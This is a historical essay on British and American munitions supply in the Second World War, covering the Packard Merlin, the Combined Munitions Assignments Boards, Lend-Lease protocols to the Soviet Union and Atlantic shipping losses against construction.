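Packard eventually outproduced any single British factory for which there are figures. Daily Kos' *The WW2 Shadow Factory system Ford built Merlin engine MOSI* (2012), an account of a museum exhibit, gives Ford's Manchester factory 30,428 Merlins by March 1946 and Rolls-Royce's main plant at Derby about 2,000 more. By 1944 Manchester was making over 400 a week, which is more than Packard averaged for Britain but close to its average when engines for American use are included.

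Packard's share of all Merlins is less certain. The usual total is 149,659, but a contributor to the discussion thread *Merlins in WW2* (2014) thought it was an addition error. Packard made 37 per cent of all Merlins if that total includes its engines, or 27 per cent if it covers only British factories.

### What Britain and America gained

Britain gained engines it could use without redesigning its aircraft. Packard Merlins powered Lancaster bombers, Mosquitos built in Canada and Australia, and Canadian Hurricanes. Britain also kept some control over the design. When the Air Corps wanted Packard to modify a Merlin for an American fighter, the Bell P-39, in January 1942, British officials agreed on condition that Rolls-Royce's representative took part and that Britain could use the results free of charge.

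The Merlin gave the United States a better high-altitude engine than its own. The main American liquid-cooled engine was the Allison V-1710. In 1937 an Air Corps engineer, Opie Chenoweth, had argued that adding a turbosupercharger, driven by exhaust gas, would make the Allison superior to the Merlin at most altitudes. McCutcheon calls this "magical thinking", because turbosuperchargers were bulky and expensive, and only two American production fighters used them. Other aircraft with the Allison performed poorly at altitude.

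The agreement to copy one Merlin engine also gave American engineers its successor. By September 1941, Chenoweth reported that a new Merlin, with two supercharger stages in series, gave about 300 horsepower more at 13,000 feet than the planned Allison. Rolls-Royce had already installed it in aircraft. Allison's equivalent was at least eight and a half months from its first experimental installation, and Chenoweth doubted that it would arrive on time. Rolls-Royce shipped the new supercharger parts to Detroit that autumn, and by December Packard was fitting them to an engine.

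They also learned how Rolls-Royce cooled, tested and ran in its engines. Packard had given up liquid-cooled aircraft engines about a decade earlier after disputes with the Army, but it became one of the largest makers of them. Some knowledge also passed to the British. Rolls-Royce's James Ellor judged the American Bendix carburettor somewhat better than the British one and thought his firm might want it for engines built in Britain.

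The best-known American use of the Merlin was in the P-51 Mustang. British buyers had asked North American Aviation to build the Curtiss P-40 under licence, but the company thought it could design a better fighter from scratch in less time. The first Mustangs had Allison engines and performed disappointingly at altitude, until the British fitted a Merlin at Hucknall in England and reworked the cooling system. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, the US Army Air Forces used the Packard-built Merlin almost exclusively in the Mustang. Britain would probably not have got this combination of an American airframe and a British engine built in America if it had insisted on the P-40.

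### The dispute over British and American types

British planners hoped for similar arrangements for whole weapons. Their proposals of July 1940 assumed that American firms would build British types of tanks, aircraft and guns, and that the American government would help. *North American Supply* judges both assumptions untenable. The more experienced firms had American Army contracts or hoped for them. They would have had to retool to build British types, give up valuable orders and perhaps annoy the War Department.

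The British argued that their weapons were proven in battle, and that an army with mixed equipment would need separate ammunition, spare parts, tools and maintenance staff. The War Department replied that American types were as good or better. It also feared that Britain might collapse and leave the United States with factories for weapons its own army could not use. French orders had already tied up some firms in this way. Once the Battle of Britain had eased that fear, the Americans put more weight on the shortage of machine tools, which they expected to last at least another fifteen months. Each side wanted to standardise on its own types to get the full benefit of mass production.

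The British case had weaknesses. The British first wanted American factories to build the Stirling as the heavy bomber, then found in October that the Halifax was far superior. Some of their objections to American weapons rested on old data. But the British had difficulty even arranging to demonstrate their weapons in the United States, so American officers had little chance to discover their own mistakes.

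The British Army wanted about 3,000 fast cruiser tanks by the middle of 1941, but British factories could supply little more than a third of them. A mission went to the United States to buy 2,000. At the end of July it watched trials of the new American M3, liked it, and reported that the War Department was already committed to making it. Britain could take the M3 or go without early American tanks, so it gave up its own design and ordered 1,500 M3s on 22 August. British experts then secured changes to the fighting compartment based on battle experience, and later American tanks combined features from both countries.

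The two countries reached much the same compromise on aircraft, building American types with British improvements such as armour, powered gun turrets and self-sealing fuel tanks. Two days after the tank order, Morgenthau offered to finance production for Britain if it was of "common types", meaning those the US Army had adopted or could adopt. *North American Supply* considers the cost of new plant more decisive than the merits of particular weapons, because only the American government could afford it.

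Field guns were harder to compromise on. In October Sir Walter Layton, sent from London to negotiate, asked for 1,800. He had been instructed to order the British 25-pounder rather than the American 105-mm gun, even if Britain had to pay the whole initial cost of development. The American Army expected to get only about 1,000 field guns in 1941 from its own orders and refused to create separate plants for British ones. On 23 October it offered instead to equip ten British divisions entirely with American weapons, with those divisions kept separate from the rest of the British Army.

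This met the British objection to mixed equipment, since each division would have one kind of ammunition and spares. But the new force would depend completely on American supplies, and Layton asked for a guarantee that the United States would maintain it. Canada remained the only North American source of the 25-pounder. The American services later adopted four other weapons on the British list: the Bofors and Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns, the 6-pounder tank gun and the 4.5-inch gun.

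### The Tizard Mission

At the end of August 1940, with the types dispute unresolved, a scientific mission led by Sir Henry Tizard began showing the Americans Britain's military secrets, in the hope of gaining access to American research and factories. The most important of the specimens and prototypes it brought was the cavity magnetron, which generated short radio waves about a hundred times more powerfully than anything the Americans had seen, and so made effective airborne radar possible. The mission also shared work on jet engines and on the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell near its target.

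In exchange, Britain got American industry to develop and mass-produce radar and proximity fuzes, though it received no fixed share of American output. American officials also became more willing to listen. *North American Supply* quotes a report to London saying that, until the mission arrived, the Americans "fully believed that they had more to give than to receive". They now welcomed a plan for British technical staff to work with them while new weapons were still being designed. The report urged London to act quickly, because requirements left out at that stage would never be added.

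The effect of the secrets is hard to separate from that of the Battle of Britain, which the Royal Air Force was winning in the same weeks. One British representative thought the air battle had done more than all the arguments to convince the Americans. The mission still seems a good deal for Britain, which lacked the capacity to exploit these inventions fully alone. But Britain could not take the secrets back if American help fell short.

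### Which designs travelled well

Britain got the Merlin built in America partly because the Americans wanted it too. They were short of powerful engines, and their 3,000 engines helped to justify the plant. The American Army had no similar reason to support making the 25-pounder, which required new ammunition and a new plant for a gun it did not intend to use. An engine was also easier to share than a gun or a tank. With a few adapters it could fit either country's aircraft, and an air force could use it without changing its bombs or ammunition.

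Packard also had the advantage of not being an established arms maker with American orders to displace. Proven designs and resident engineers helped, but Rolls-Royce kept changing the drawings, which caused delays. American resistance continued despite Packard's success. In April 1941, after a conference on Packard's design changes and delivery schedule, Captain C. S. Irvine of the Air Corps recommended against mass-producing any more foreign engines when an American design of similar power existed, even an experimental one. Officials had considered building Rolls-Royce's larger Griffon in the United States in 1940, but the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's list of all known Packard aircraft engines does not include it.

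The Americans had less reason to hold back equipment built to British designs than types both countries could use. Two days after Pearl Harbor, the Air Corps ordered manufacturers to stop shipments to allies, and two Merlin engines boxed for Canada stayed in Detroit. Major James Doolittle, the Air Corps's liaison officer there, pointed out that the engines suited only British aircraft, so the Americans could not use them. By 24 December the Air Corps had told Packard that it could go on shipping British engines. The M3 tanks lacked this protection because the American Army could use them too.

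## Securing a share of output once the owner is at war

Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington halted all deliveries of war material to the Lend-Lease countries, including goods aboard ships in American harbours. Within a day, officers released most of the goods already signed for at the ship's side. On 9 December they received orders to release all ground weapons that the American Army did not use, and most of the common types followed over the next few days.

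Paying cash did not stop the Americans from taking equipment Britain had ordered. British officials had feared losing 1,200 aircraft. According to Hall and colleagues, the Americans took 379 aircraft and 766 engines from Britain's cash contracts, and another 200 aircraft that Britain expected as aid. They also took 5 million rounds of heavy machine-gun ammunition from British contracts.

The longer-term danger to Britain's share of American output came from Americans who supported the war. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had long believed that the United States would have to fight. He therefore wanted to equip American forces first, and thought that Britain would gain more from a strong American army than from extra weapons immediately. Before Pearl Harbor, people who shared his view had done more than the isolationists to limit Britain's share, and after the attack the whole administration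 agreed with him.

A few days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the British Ministry of Supply sorted its army requests by urgency. It was willing to wait for American-type artillery, but would not give up tanks, heavy trucks and ammunition for North Africa, or the machine tools and special materials that British factories needed. Britain expected that by 1943 it could equip its own army with little American help, so its main problem was supplying the army through 1942.

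### The Combined Munitions Assignments Board

Churchill, Roosevelt and their staffs designed a system for sharing weapons at the Arcadia conference in Washington, which ended on 14 January 1942. Both sides agreed that finished weapons should go wherever strategy required, regardless of who had made or ordered them, but they disagreed about who should decide. The British wanted a board in Washington to divide American output between the two countries and a board in London to divide British output. Each country would then supply the allies in its own sphere. Roosevelt at first proposed two independent boards, but General George Marshall, the US Army's Chief of Staff, objected.

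The State Department's *United States Minutes* record the argument at the last meeting. Marshall said that an agency independent of operations should not control the equipment that operations depended on, and he wanted a single command post in Washington. Lord Beaverbrook, the British Minister of Supply, asked whether matters would have to be referred to Washington, and Roosevelt said they would. Churchill suggested trying the system for a month before announcing it, and the system lasted until the end of the war.

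Under the agreement that created the common pool, printed in the State Department's *Joint Memorandum of the President and the Prime Minister* (1942), committees in Washington and London would "advise on all assignments", and Roosevelt and Churchill would settle any differences together. Both committees, soon called the Combined Munitions Assignments Boards, came under the Combined Chiefs of Staff, made up of the American service chiefs and representatives of their British counterparts. The Combined Chiefs could change or reject a board's recommendations.

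The Washington Board assigned American output. It had three American and three British officers, with Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, as chairman. The London Board, under Oliver Lyttelton, assigned British output and divided bulk assignments from Washington among the countries in Britain's sphere. About forty countries made claims on the two boards. Canada wanted a seat in Washington, but the Board feared that other countries would ask for one too. In November 1942 Canada set up its own board to assign Canadian output.

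*North American Supply* describes Hopkins as the only person on whom all sides could agree. He had to mediate between the American services as well as between the two countries. His influence went beyond chairing meetings. In June 1942 the Chinese foreign minister, T. V. Soong, feared that China would receive no munitions in July. In *Major General J. H. Burns to Mr. Harry L. Hopkins*, Burns reported assuring Soong that the Board would not withhold them without Hopkins's approval. Burns ran the Board's staff, so Hopkins seems to have had a veto, at least on this question.

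### From a bid to a decision

If the British Army wanted American tanks, the War Office in London sent a bid to the British Army Staff in Washington, which took it to the US War Department. Tank officials there compared it with bids from the American Army and other allies, then passed it to the Board's ground committee, on which the British Army Staff had a member. Separate committees handled aircraft and naval equipment. The Board approved the committee's decision or settled any dispute. If the British still objected, they could appeal to the Combined Chiefs and finally to Roosevelt and Churchill. In May 1942 the ground committee dealt with 449 types of American-made equipment, of which 228 were for the American Army alone.

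For the first year or more, the Board made firm assignments only one month ahead and tentative ones for the next two. In 1942 the War Department introduced a rule that it would take back anything assigned to an ally but not shipped within 45 days, so Britain could lose weapons because it was short of ships. The Department later extended the limit to 60 and then 75 days.

A separate ordering process determined what the factories built. From August 1942 the War Department listed the production it wanted in an Army Supply Programme, which it revised about every six months. The British submitted their needs up to two years ahead. If they left something out, they had little chance of getting it later, and even the quantities "provided for the British" were in practice maximums, still subject to assignment. The Soviet Union was an exception, because its supply protocols promised it fixed quantities.

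Deciding late made sense because nobody could know a year ahead where the fighting would be, but it made it hard for Britain to plan its own production and shipping. Some British factories also depended on what the Americans agreed to make. For example, Britain planned a huge output of Sten sub-machine guns without first arranging enough ammunition. It asked the United States for 100 million rounds a month. The Americans offered 35 million, although their plants had once made about 57 million in a month, because they were short of raw materials and would not cut production of their own ammunition. The British request may also have been too high, since Britain asked for none for 1944.

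### What Britain expected and what it received

In September 1941 British and American officials in London estimated American output up to June 1942 and provisionally divided the surplus beyond American needs between Britain and the Soviet Union. Hall and colleagues compare the share Britain expected with what it received.

| Allocations to the United Kingdom, October 1941 to June 1942 | Provisional | Actual | Change, per cent |
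|---|---|---|---|
| Medium tanks | 1,406 | 2,780 | +98 |
| Light tanks | 1,800 | 676 | −62 |
| 75-mm ammunition (thousand rounds) | 350 | 863 | +147 |
| .30-inch ammunition (million rounds) | 242 | 607 | +151 |
| Heavy bombers | 188 | 171 | −9 |
| Medium bombers | 831 | 517 | −38 |
| Light bombers | 2,710 | 1,248 | −54 |
| Fighters | 3,611 | 2,046 | −43 |
| Naval reconnaissance aircraft | 194 | 49 | −75 |
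| All these aircraft | 7,534 | 4,031 | −46 |

Britain received 3,503 fewer aircraft than the 7,534 it had expected, a shortfall of 3,503 ÷ 7,534, or 46.5 per cent.

Britain's share of medium tanks also fell, from an expected 60 per cent to 51 per cent. It still received almost twice as many tanks as planned, which implies that American factories built more than twice as many as forecast. Aircraft output was slightly below the forecast, and Britain's share of combat aircraft fell from a promised 53 per cent to 28 per cent, so the smaller share accounts for nearly all of the shortfall in combat aircraft. One reason for the smaller share was that American air units could get into action much sooner than American ground forces.

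In the second half of 1942, the fast growth of American output no longer made up for Britain's falling share. Between the first and second halves of the year, Britain's share of medium tanks fell from 57 to 23 per cent and its share of combat aircraft from 27 to 19 per cent. It received slightly fewer of both.

American forces also had a strong claim. In March Marshall told the Combined Chiefs that most of the thirty American divisions that had existed for over a year had only half their equipment. The Board was supposed to weigh such claims against strategy, but it had no agreed strategy to apply. It had been asking for guidance since February and received a little at the end of July, when the Allies decided to invade North Africa. According to *North American Supply*, it did not get adequate guidance until the Casablanca conference of January 1943. Until then the Board divided weapons country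 by country and month by month.

### The 1942 aircraft agreements

The Royal Air Force (RAF) could not plan its training and operations a month at a time, so the two air forces made longer agreements of their own. The first, the Slessor agreement, broke down in 1941. In January 1942 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, and Sir Charles Portal, Chief of the British Air Staff, signed another, under which the RAF was to get 3,800 combat aircraft by the end of May. It was assigned only 2,478, or 65 per cent.

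At first, most of the aircraft the RAF was missing had not gone to American forces. A British analysis of the first quarter, when the RAF was about 400 aircraft short, found that 112 of 117 promised Boston bombers had gone to the Soviet Union. The manufacturer had not started building another 73 bombers, and British inspectors had rejected 57 of 60 Lightning fighters.

By spring, however, the US Army Air Forces had crews trained and waiting for aircraft. In March Marshall offered to send five air groups to Egypt with aircraft taken from British allocations, according to a US Army history on ibiblio. In May Hopkins warned the British that the American public was turning against sending aircraft abroad while American pilots had none to fly. On 20 May Roosevelt told Churchill that American crews should fly American-made aircraft wherever possible. Churchill accepted the principle but warned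 that by the following spring Britain would have a hundred fewer squadrons than planned.

The revised agreement of June cut the RAF's allocation for June to November from 5,750 combat aircraft to 2,700, and from 850 transport aircraft to 50. In return, the Americans promised a nearly equal increase in their own front-line strength at British bases. If those squadrons arrived on time, the Allies would lose little striking power, though Britain would control less of it. But by September production failures had left the RAF short of another 576 light bombers, and the Americans had dropped a plan to send four fighter groups to the Middle East. Hall and colleagues conclude that the new policy appreciably reduced the immediate pressure on the enemy.

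### Tanks for Egypt

In the same month, the Americans gave up tanks that their own army was waiting for. By mid-June, General Erwin Rommel's forces had left the British Eighth Army with almost no armour, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Allied Strategic Debates* (2020). Tobruk surrendered on 21 June, while Churchill was in Washington. By Defense Media Network's account, Roosevelt asked how he could help, and Churchill requested as many Sherman tanks as the Americans could spare.

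Marshall first offered a whole American armoured division. Defense Media Network says he changed the plan because the division would take longer to send than its weapons. *North American Supply* says that sending the division would have cut too deeply into the build-up of American forces in Britain. Marshall instead took 300 Shermans and 100 self-propelled guns from two armoured divisions and sent them to Egypt. In a message reprinted in *Documents Relating to New Zealand's Participation in the Second World War 1939–45*, Churchill said the tanks came "from the very hands of the American troops".

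The shipment shows that the Americans would put an ally's urgent need ahead of their own training. But the decision was Roosevelt and Marshall's, and they could also put American needs first. In August, with American troops fighting on Guadalcanal, Roosevelt told his service chiefs to support both active American fronts properly, even if this delayed commitments to Britain.

### The other combined boards

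Of the four other combined boards that Britain and the United States set up in 1942, the Combined Raw Materials Board, created in January, worked best. Britain needed American steel and zinc, while the United States relied on the British Commonwealth for much of its tin, manganese, mica and natural rubber. The board allocated scarce materials and arranged for one government to buy for both, so that they did not bid against each other. When Japan cut off about 90 per cent of the Allies' natural rubber, the board helped to secure a large synthetic rubber industry in the United States. In July 1943 its British member said that the governments had carried out all its recommendations. The board had wisely left steel alone, since British needs were a small part of American output.

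The Combined Shipping Adjustment Board, also created in January, tried to co-ordinate the two merchant fleets, but each government kept control of its own ships. In June Roosevelt and Churchill added a Combined Food Board and a Combined Production and Resources Board, which was supposed to fit the two countries' munitions programmes together. Roosevelt instructed the Combined Chiefs to keep the production board informed of military requirements, but they were unwilling to discuss strategy with civilians, so the board could not set general priorities for war production.

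### The Commonwealth's share of American munitions

Allen's figures, reprinted in *North American Supply*, cover both cash purchases and Lend-Lease for the whole British Commonwealth and Empire.

| | American munitions output, $ million | Supplied to the Commonwealth, $ million | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 (second half) | 2,000 | 400 | 19.1 |
| 1941 | 8,600 | 1,500 | 17.3 |
| 1942 | 32,000 | 3,300 | 10.5 |
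| 1943 | 54,400 | 6,700 | 12.3 |
| 1944 | 57,700 | 7,100 | 12.3 |
| 1945 (first half) | 25,500 | 2,100 | 8.1 |
| Total | 180,200 | 21,100 | 11.7 |

The Commonwealth's share of American output fell sharply when the United States entered the war, but the value of the supplies it received more than doubled in 1942 and doubled again in 1943. Over the five years, it received 21 per cent of American vehicles and 16 per cent of aircraft, but less than 9 per cent of ships.

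### A shared pool or an American decision

At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Churchill described the system as a "wholehearted pooling of resources". Some evidence supports this view. The British had full information about American output, a voice on every committee and a right of appeal. In January 1943 the head of the British Army Staff said that the Washington Board usually met a reasonable British claim if the military case was convincing. The Americans also kept making some weapons that only the British could use, including 12 percent of the rifles they produced in the two years after Pearl Harbor.

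When both countries wanted the same scarce weapons and disagreed about who needed them more, the system was closer to an American decision with British advice than to a shared pool. In the aircraft dispute, the Americans decided that their own crews came first, and Churchill could only negotiate over the details. From mid-1942, British members of the assignment committees dissented more often, and the Board increasingly rejected their appeals.

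How the Americans proposed to end the system supports this reading. In 1945 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that the Washington Board was no longer necessary, and objected that it let the British oppose sending American munitions to other countries. They advised him to ask Churchill to agree to abolish the Board, and to abolish it by executive order if Churchill refused. Their objection also suggests that British advice had carried some weight.

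## Promising supplies to the Soviet Union and meeting the promise

Each year the Soviet Union negotiated a supply protocol, a written list of the quantities that the Western Allies promised to offer, whereas Britain had to bid for American weapons month by month. The Allies fell well short of their promises in the first two years and roughly kept them afterwards, though the size of the shortfall depends on whether one counts goods at the factory, at the port or on arrival.

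### The four protocols

Averell Harriman, Roosevelt's Lend-Lease representative in London, and Lord Beaverbrook negotiated the First Protocol with Stalin in Moscow. Dated 1 October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, it covered the nine months to June 1942. The Second, Third and Fourth Protocols each ran from July to June, and Canada joined Britain and the United States as a supplier from the Third. According to Coakley, in *The Persian Corridor as a Route for Aid to the USSR*, no other Lend-Lease commitment took the form of a protocol. Negotiations usually overran, and the governments signed both the Second and the Third in October, more than three months after supplies under them had begun.

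The lists included tanks, explosives, dried eggs, locomotives and many grades of steel. For the First Protocol, the Presidential Library's *The conference on reciprocal military deliveries opened in Moscow* gives 85,000 trucks from the United States, and 3,500 tanks and 4,500 aircraft from both Allies. The tank and aircraft totals are probably swapped, since the monthly rates were 500 tanks and 400 aircraft. Britain and the United States took on roughly equal obligations in the First Protocol, but the United States was to supply most of the goods in the Second.

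By the Fourth Protocol, the Americans were offering more than they could be sure of shipping. Leo Crowley, head of the Foreign Economic Administration, which by then ran Lend-Lease, reported in *The Soviet Supply Program* (1944) that they offered 7.4 million short tons (of 2,000 pounds each). They asked the Soviet government to choose at least 5.7 million tons, for which they guaranteed ships, and would buy the rest as a reserve in case more ships became available.

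Each protocol had a clause to protect the suppliers. The clause in the Second Protocol said that "any program of this sort must be tentative in character" and could change with the course of the war, because of shortages of goods or ships. Coakley thinks the suppliers could not really use these clauses to escape their commitments unless the Soviet side agreed. The Soviets pressed constantly for full delivery, and Washington and London were too anxious to keep them in the war to refuse.

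The suppliers only had to make most goods "available" in the United States. According to a secret status report of June 1944 in the files of the U.S. Treasury Department (1944), an aircraft met the protocol requirement when it left the factory. Food and petroleum counted only once they were exported. The Allies were also responsible for most of the shipping, so they had a second target, measured in tons of cargo leaving North American ports.

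### Promised, available, shipped and arrived

The tonnages below are in long tons of 2,240 pounds and count cargo shipped, whether or not it arrived. The First Protocol tonnage is the status report's running total minus later shipments, and the Third Protocol tonnage includes a forecast for the protocol's last month. The values are sums of the quarterly figures for American shipments in Harrison's *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945* (1993).

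| Protocol | Promised, million long tons | Shipped, million long tons | Share of promise met | American shipments, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (October 1941 to June 1942) | Quantities by item | 1.6 | About 75% | 512 |
| Second (1942–43) | 4.0 | 2.9 | 73% | 1,961 |
| Third (1943–44) | 4.6 | 5.9 | 129% | 3,406 |
| Fourth (1944–45) | 5.1 (minimum) | | 95% by 8 May 1945 | 3,141 |

The percentages for the First and Fourth Protocols come from Coakley, who compares deliveries with promises but doesn't say when he counted supplies as delivered. The Fourth was ahead of schedule when Germany surrendered, since about 15 per cent of its year remained.

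The surplus under the Third Protocol is less impressive than it looks. The goods the Soviet Union had selected added up to more tonnage than the Allies had promised to ship, so the tonnage target was easier to meet than the targets for individual items. Item by item, the Americans came close to what they had offered but did not greatly exceed it.

| American-made equipment, July 1943 to May 1944 | Offered | Made available | Exported |
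|---|---|---|---|
| Medium tanks | 1,834 | 1,749 | 1,706 |
| Fighters, bombers and transport aircraft | 5,445 | 5,366 | 5,298 |
| Trucks and jeeps | 142,000 | 148,387 | 131,715 |

Trucks and jeeps show how much the definition matters. The Americans had made 6,387 more available than they had promised for those eleven months, a surplus of 4.5 per cent, but had exported 10,285 fewer than promised, a shortfall of 7 per cent. Neither figure shows how many reached the Soviet Union, because some of the exported vehicles were still at sea or had sunk.

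The status report tracks aircraft from the factory to Soviet pilots. From October 1941 to May 1944, factories delivered 10,824 aircraft for the Soviet Union. Of these, 10,429 had left North America, 9,624 had reached their destination, and Soviet pilots had taken over 9,227. That was 15 per cent fewer than the factories had delivered. Part of the gap was only delay, since some aircraft were still on the way or awaiting assembly.

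British figures had the same ambiguity. In May 1944 an MP asked Churchill whether the totals he had just announced covered goods handed over to the Russians or only goods sent. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament, Churchill conceded that the MP had found "a chink in my armour". He said the written statement counted supplies "despatched" and the figure probably excluded losses, though goods lost at sea had been despatched too.

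### Why the Allies fell behind

The 1.1-million-ton shortfall under the Second Protocol was cargo that never left port, so sinkings did not directly cause it. The Allies fell behind for several other reasons, whose importance changed over time.

Slow production delayed deliveries under the First Protocol more than anything else. American factories were still tooling up, and deliveries halted after Pearl Harbor, only two months into the programme. The Americans did not have enough goods and ships ready to start making up the deficit until April 1942. Industrial plant took much longer to deliver. The Americans approved an aluminium rolling mill in December 1941, but by May 1944 they had exported only about four-fifths of it by value.

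Others also wanted the goods that were available, chiefly the American Army in training and the British Army in the Middle East. Roosevelt repeatedly ruled in favour of the Soviet Union. In March 1942, *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom* (Welles, 1942) relayed a message from Hopkins that the President was ordering ships for the full protocol "regardless of any other shipping commitments". Hopkins added that, in effect, the protocol now came before any other part of the American war programme.

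Ships were scarce from the start. According to *Arctic convoys of World War II*, the Moscow negotiators estimated that the First Protocol needed 1.5 million tons of shipping, of which the Soviet Union could provide less than a tenth. Once Roosevelt had found more cargo ships, there were too few escorts for them. In April 1942, 63 ships left American ports for northern Russia, and planners expected 107 to sail in convoy in May. But the Royal Navy could protect only three convoys of 25 to 35 ships every two months. A backlog of ships built up at Iceland, and many had to unload in Britain.

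When the Americans and British settled what to offer under the Second Protocol, they assumed that the Arctic route could carry more than three million short tons in the year and the Persian Gulf another million. Both estimates were unrealistic. The British suspended the Arctic convoys in July after heavy losses, and again in October and November because the landings in North Africa needed the escorts. The Persian ports and railway were far from ready. A more cautious offer would have reduced the recorded shortfall without increasing the supplies delivered.

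By the end of May 1944 the enemy had also sunk 481,000 of the 9.8 million long tons shipped from North America, or 5 per cent. Britain lost about 15 per cent of its shipments up to March 1944, mostly on the Arctic route. The danger of attack probably kept more cargo from reaching the Soviet Union than the sinkings did, because it stopped convoys from sailing.

Soviet decisions also slowed deliveries. Until the spring of 1942 the Soviet government insisted on the Arctic route and wanted only trucks and aircraft sent through Iran. Coakley suggests it wanted supplies to arrive quickly and near the front, and feared a strong British or American presence close to its border. Both concerns were understandable, but they gave the British little reason to commit scarce men and materials to Iranian ports. The Soviet government was also unco-operative at first about flying aircraft in from Alaska.

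Soviet historians later argued that the Allies excused irregular and incomplete deliveries by citing plans for a second front in France that they did not intend to carry out. The suspensions of autumn 1942 give this argument some support, since the escorts went to an operation that Stalin did not regard as a second front. But Roosevelt's shipping orders are hard to reconcile with any deliberate policy of withholding supplies.

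### What the three countries sent, and when

The *Twentieth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* lists American shipments up to June 1945. Subtracting the status report's figures gives their rough timing.

| Exported from North America | To June 1943 | July 1943 to May 1944 | June 1944 to June 1945 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 3,200 | 1,700 | 2,100 | 7,000 |
| Aircraft | 5,100 | 5,300 | 4,000 | 14,450 |
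| Trucks and jeeps | 137,000 | 132,000 | 146,000 | 415,000 |

In the 21 months covered by the first column, the Americans exported 137,000 trucks and jeeps, though they had promised 85,000 trucks for the first nine months alone. By June 1943 they had sent nearly half of the tanks they would send during the war, but only a third of the trucks and jeeps. As Soviet tank output recovered, the Soviet government asked for more transport, machinery, metals and food.

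The United States also shipped 8,200 anti-aircraft guns, 343,000 tons of explosives, 2.7 million tons of steel and 810,000 tons of other metals such as copper and aluminium. It sent machine tools worth $320 million and electric generators worth $171 million. The Americans bought the Ford Motor Company's tyre plant and began shipping it to the Soviet Union, with a power station to run it.

Hansard's *Russia British Empire War Assistance* reproduces a list of British and Canadian supplies that the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, gave Parliament in 1946. It covers goods sent between October 1941 and March 1946, including some civilian goods sent after the war. Britain and Canada sent 5,218 tanks, of which 1,388 were Canadian. The list also includes 7,411 aircraft, but 3,129 of these came straight from American factories, in exchange for British aircraft supplied to American forces in Europe.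 These are already in the American total, so adding the two lists would count them twice. Without them, Britain sent 4,282 aircraft.

Britain also sent 4,020 lorries and ambulances, a tiny number compared with the American trucks. Its raw materials were more significant, and most came from the Empire. They included 114,000 tons of rubber and 28,000 tons of tin, while Canada supplied 30,000 tons of aluminium and 27,000 tons of copper.

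British weapons came earlier than most American supplies. Britain had sent half of the tanks it would eventually provide by January 1943, and 96 per cent by March 1944. American shipments started slowly, at $167 million in the first quarter of 1942, and peaked at $988 million in the last quarter of 1943. About 57 per cent of the American goods by value left in the second half of 1943 and in 1944, after the Soviet victory at Stalingrad.

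### Aid without conditions

The Soviet leaders had at first preferred a loan to Lend-Lease, perhaps because they expected Lend-Lease to come with political conditions. They dropped this preference in September 1941, when German armies were threatening Leningrad and Moscow. The Americans could then have asked for commitments about eastern Europe, or for military and economic information, but Roosevelt refused to do so. Harrison explains that Roosevelt thought conditions would get in the way of the main task of helping the Russians fight Germany, and that unconditional aid might reduce Soviet mistrust.

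In its master agreement of June 1942, the Soviet Union made the same commitment on trade as Britain. Unlike Britain, it did not have to disclose its finances or sell an asset comparable to American Viscose. Britain set stricter terms than the United States for civilian goods, for which the Soviet government paid 40 per cent in gold or dollars and the rest on credit.

By the spring of 1943, some American Army planners were arguing that the United States should consider sending the Soviet Union less and using the equipment to prepare its own invasion of Europe. They wanted to give allies only what those allies could use better and sooner than American forces could. They also thought the United States would need military strength to get its way in the peace settlement. Resistance to unconditional aid grew during 1943 and 1944, though it did not change the policy at once.

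Roosevelt argued that the Soviet Union had to stay in the war, although the planners of an invasion from the west wanted to send it fewer supplies. In July 1942, with the Arctic convoys about to stop, he told his advisers that aid must continue for as long as delivery was possible and that "Russia must be encouraged to continue resistance". American and British leaders agreed that the invasion would be practically impossible unless most of the German army was fighting in the east.

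This argument was strong in 1941 and 1942, when the Soviet Union might have collapsed and the Americans were badly placed to demand concessions because they were a quarter behind on their own promises. It was weaker by the middle of 1943, when nearly three-quarters of American shipments by value were still to come and a Soviet defeat had become unlikely. The Allies still needed the Red Army to tie down German divisions, so threatening to cut supplies would have been risky. Asking how the Soviet Union was using the supplies would have been less risky, and the answers might have improved the programme. Harrison notes that some imported machines rusted in Soviet railway yards, probably because there were no factory buildings to put them in or workers to run them.

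## Crossing the Atlantic: ships sunk against ships built

American supplies had to cross the Atlantic to Britain in merchant ships, and German submarines, known as U-boats, were sinking those ships. In what is often called the tonnage war, Germany aimed to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could build them, until Britain could no longer import enough to feed its people and run its factories. Sinking even an empty ship helped Germany, because it left the Allies with less cargo space for later voyages.

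Over the course of 1942 and 1943, American shipyards enabled the Allies to come to build ships faster than they lost them. But most of the new ships stayed under American control, so British imports kept falling for months after the Allied fleet as a whole began to grow.

### Counting in one unit

The balance for any period is the tonnage of new ships minus the tonnage lost. Construction totals are usually in deadweight tons, while most loss totals are in gross tons. A typical wartime cargo ship had about three deadweight tons for every two gross tons. In 1942, construction came to 10.68 million deadweight tons, or about 7.12 million gross tons, and losses came to 8.34 million gross tons, so the Allies had a deficit of about 1.2 million gross tons. Subtracting the losses from the deadweight figure without converting it gives a false surplus of 2.34 million tons.

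The construction figures below come from *North American Supply* and cover the United States, Britain and Canada. The loss figures come from the Office of War Information's *Allied Merchant Ship Losses 1939 to 1943* (1944). They cover British, Allied and neutral ships, including those lost to accidents and storms.

| Year | Built, million deadweight tons | Built, million gross tons (converted) | Lost, million gross tons | Balance, million gross tons |
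|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.28 | 0.85 | 4.55 | −3.70 |
| 1941 | 2.29 | 1.53 | 4.69 | −3.16 |
| 1942 | 10.68 | 7.12 | 8.34 | −1.22 |
| 1943 | 22.03 | 14.69 | 3.65 | +11.04 |
| 1944 | 17.23 | 11.48 | about 2.2 | about +9.3 |

The official loss figures end with 1943. The figure for 1944 is an estimate that assumes losses continued at the rate of the last quarter of 1943. If losses in 1944 had instead matched those for all of 1943, the surplus would still have been nearly 8 million tons.

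The conversion between deadweight and gross tons is also approximate. *The Month the Tonnage War was Lost*, from the shipping database ww2sunkenships.ca, puts American and Canadian construction at 37.7 million gross tons, which implies about 1.4 deadweight tons to the gross ton. At that ratio, the 1942 deficit shrinks to about 0.8 million tons.

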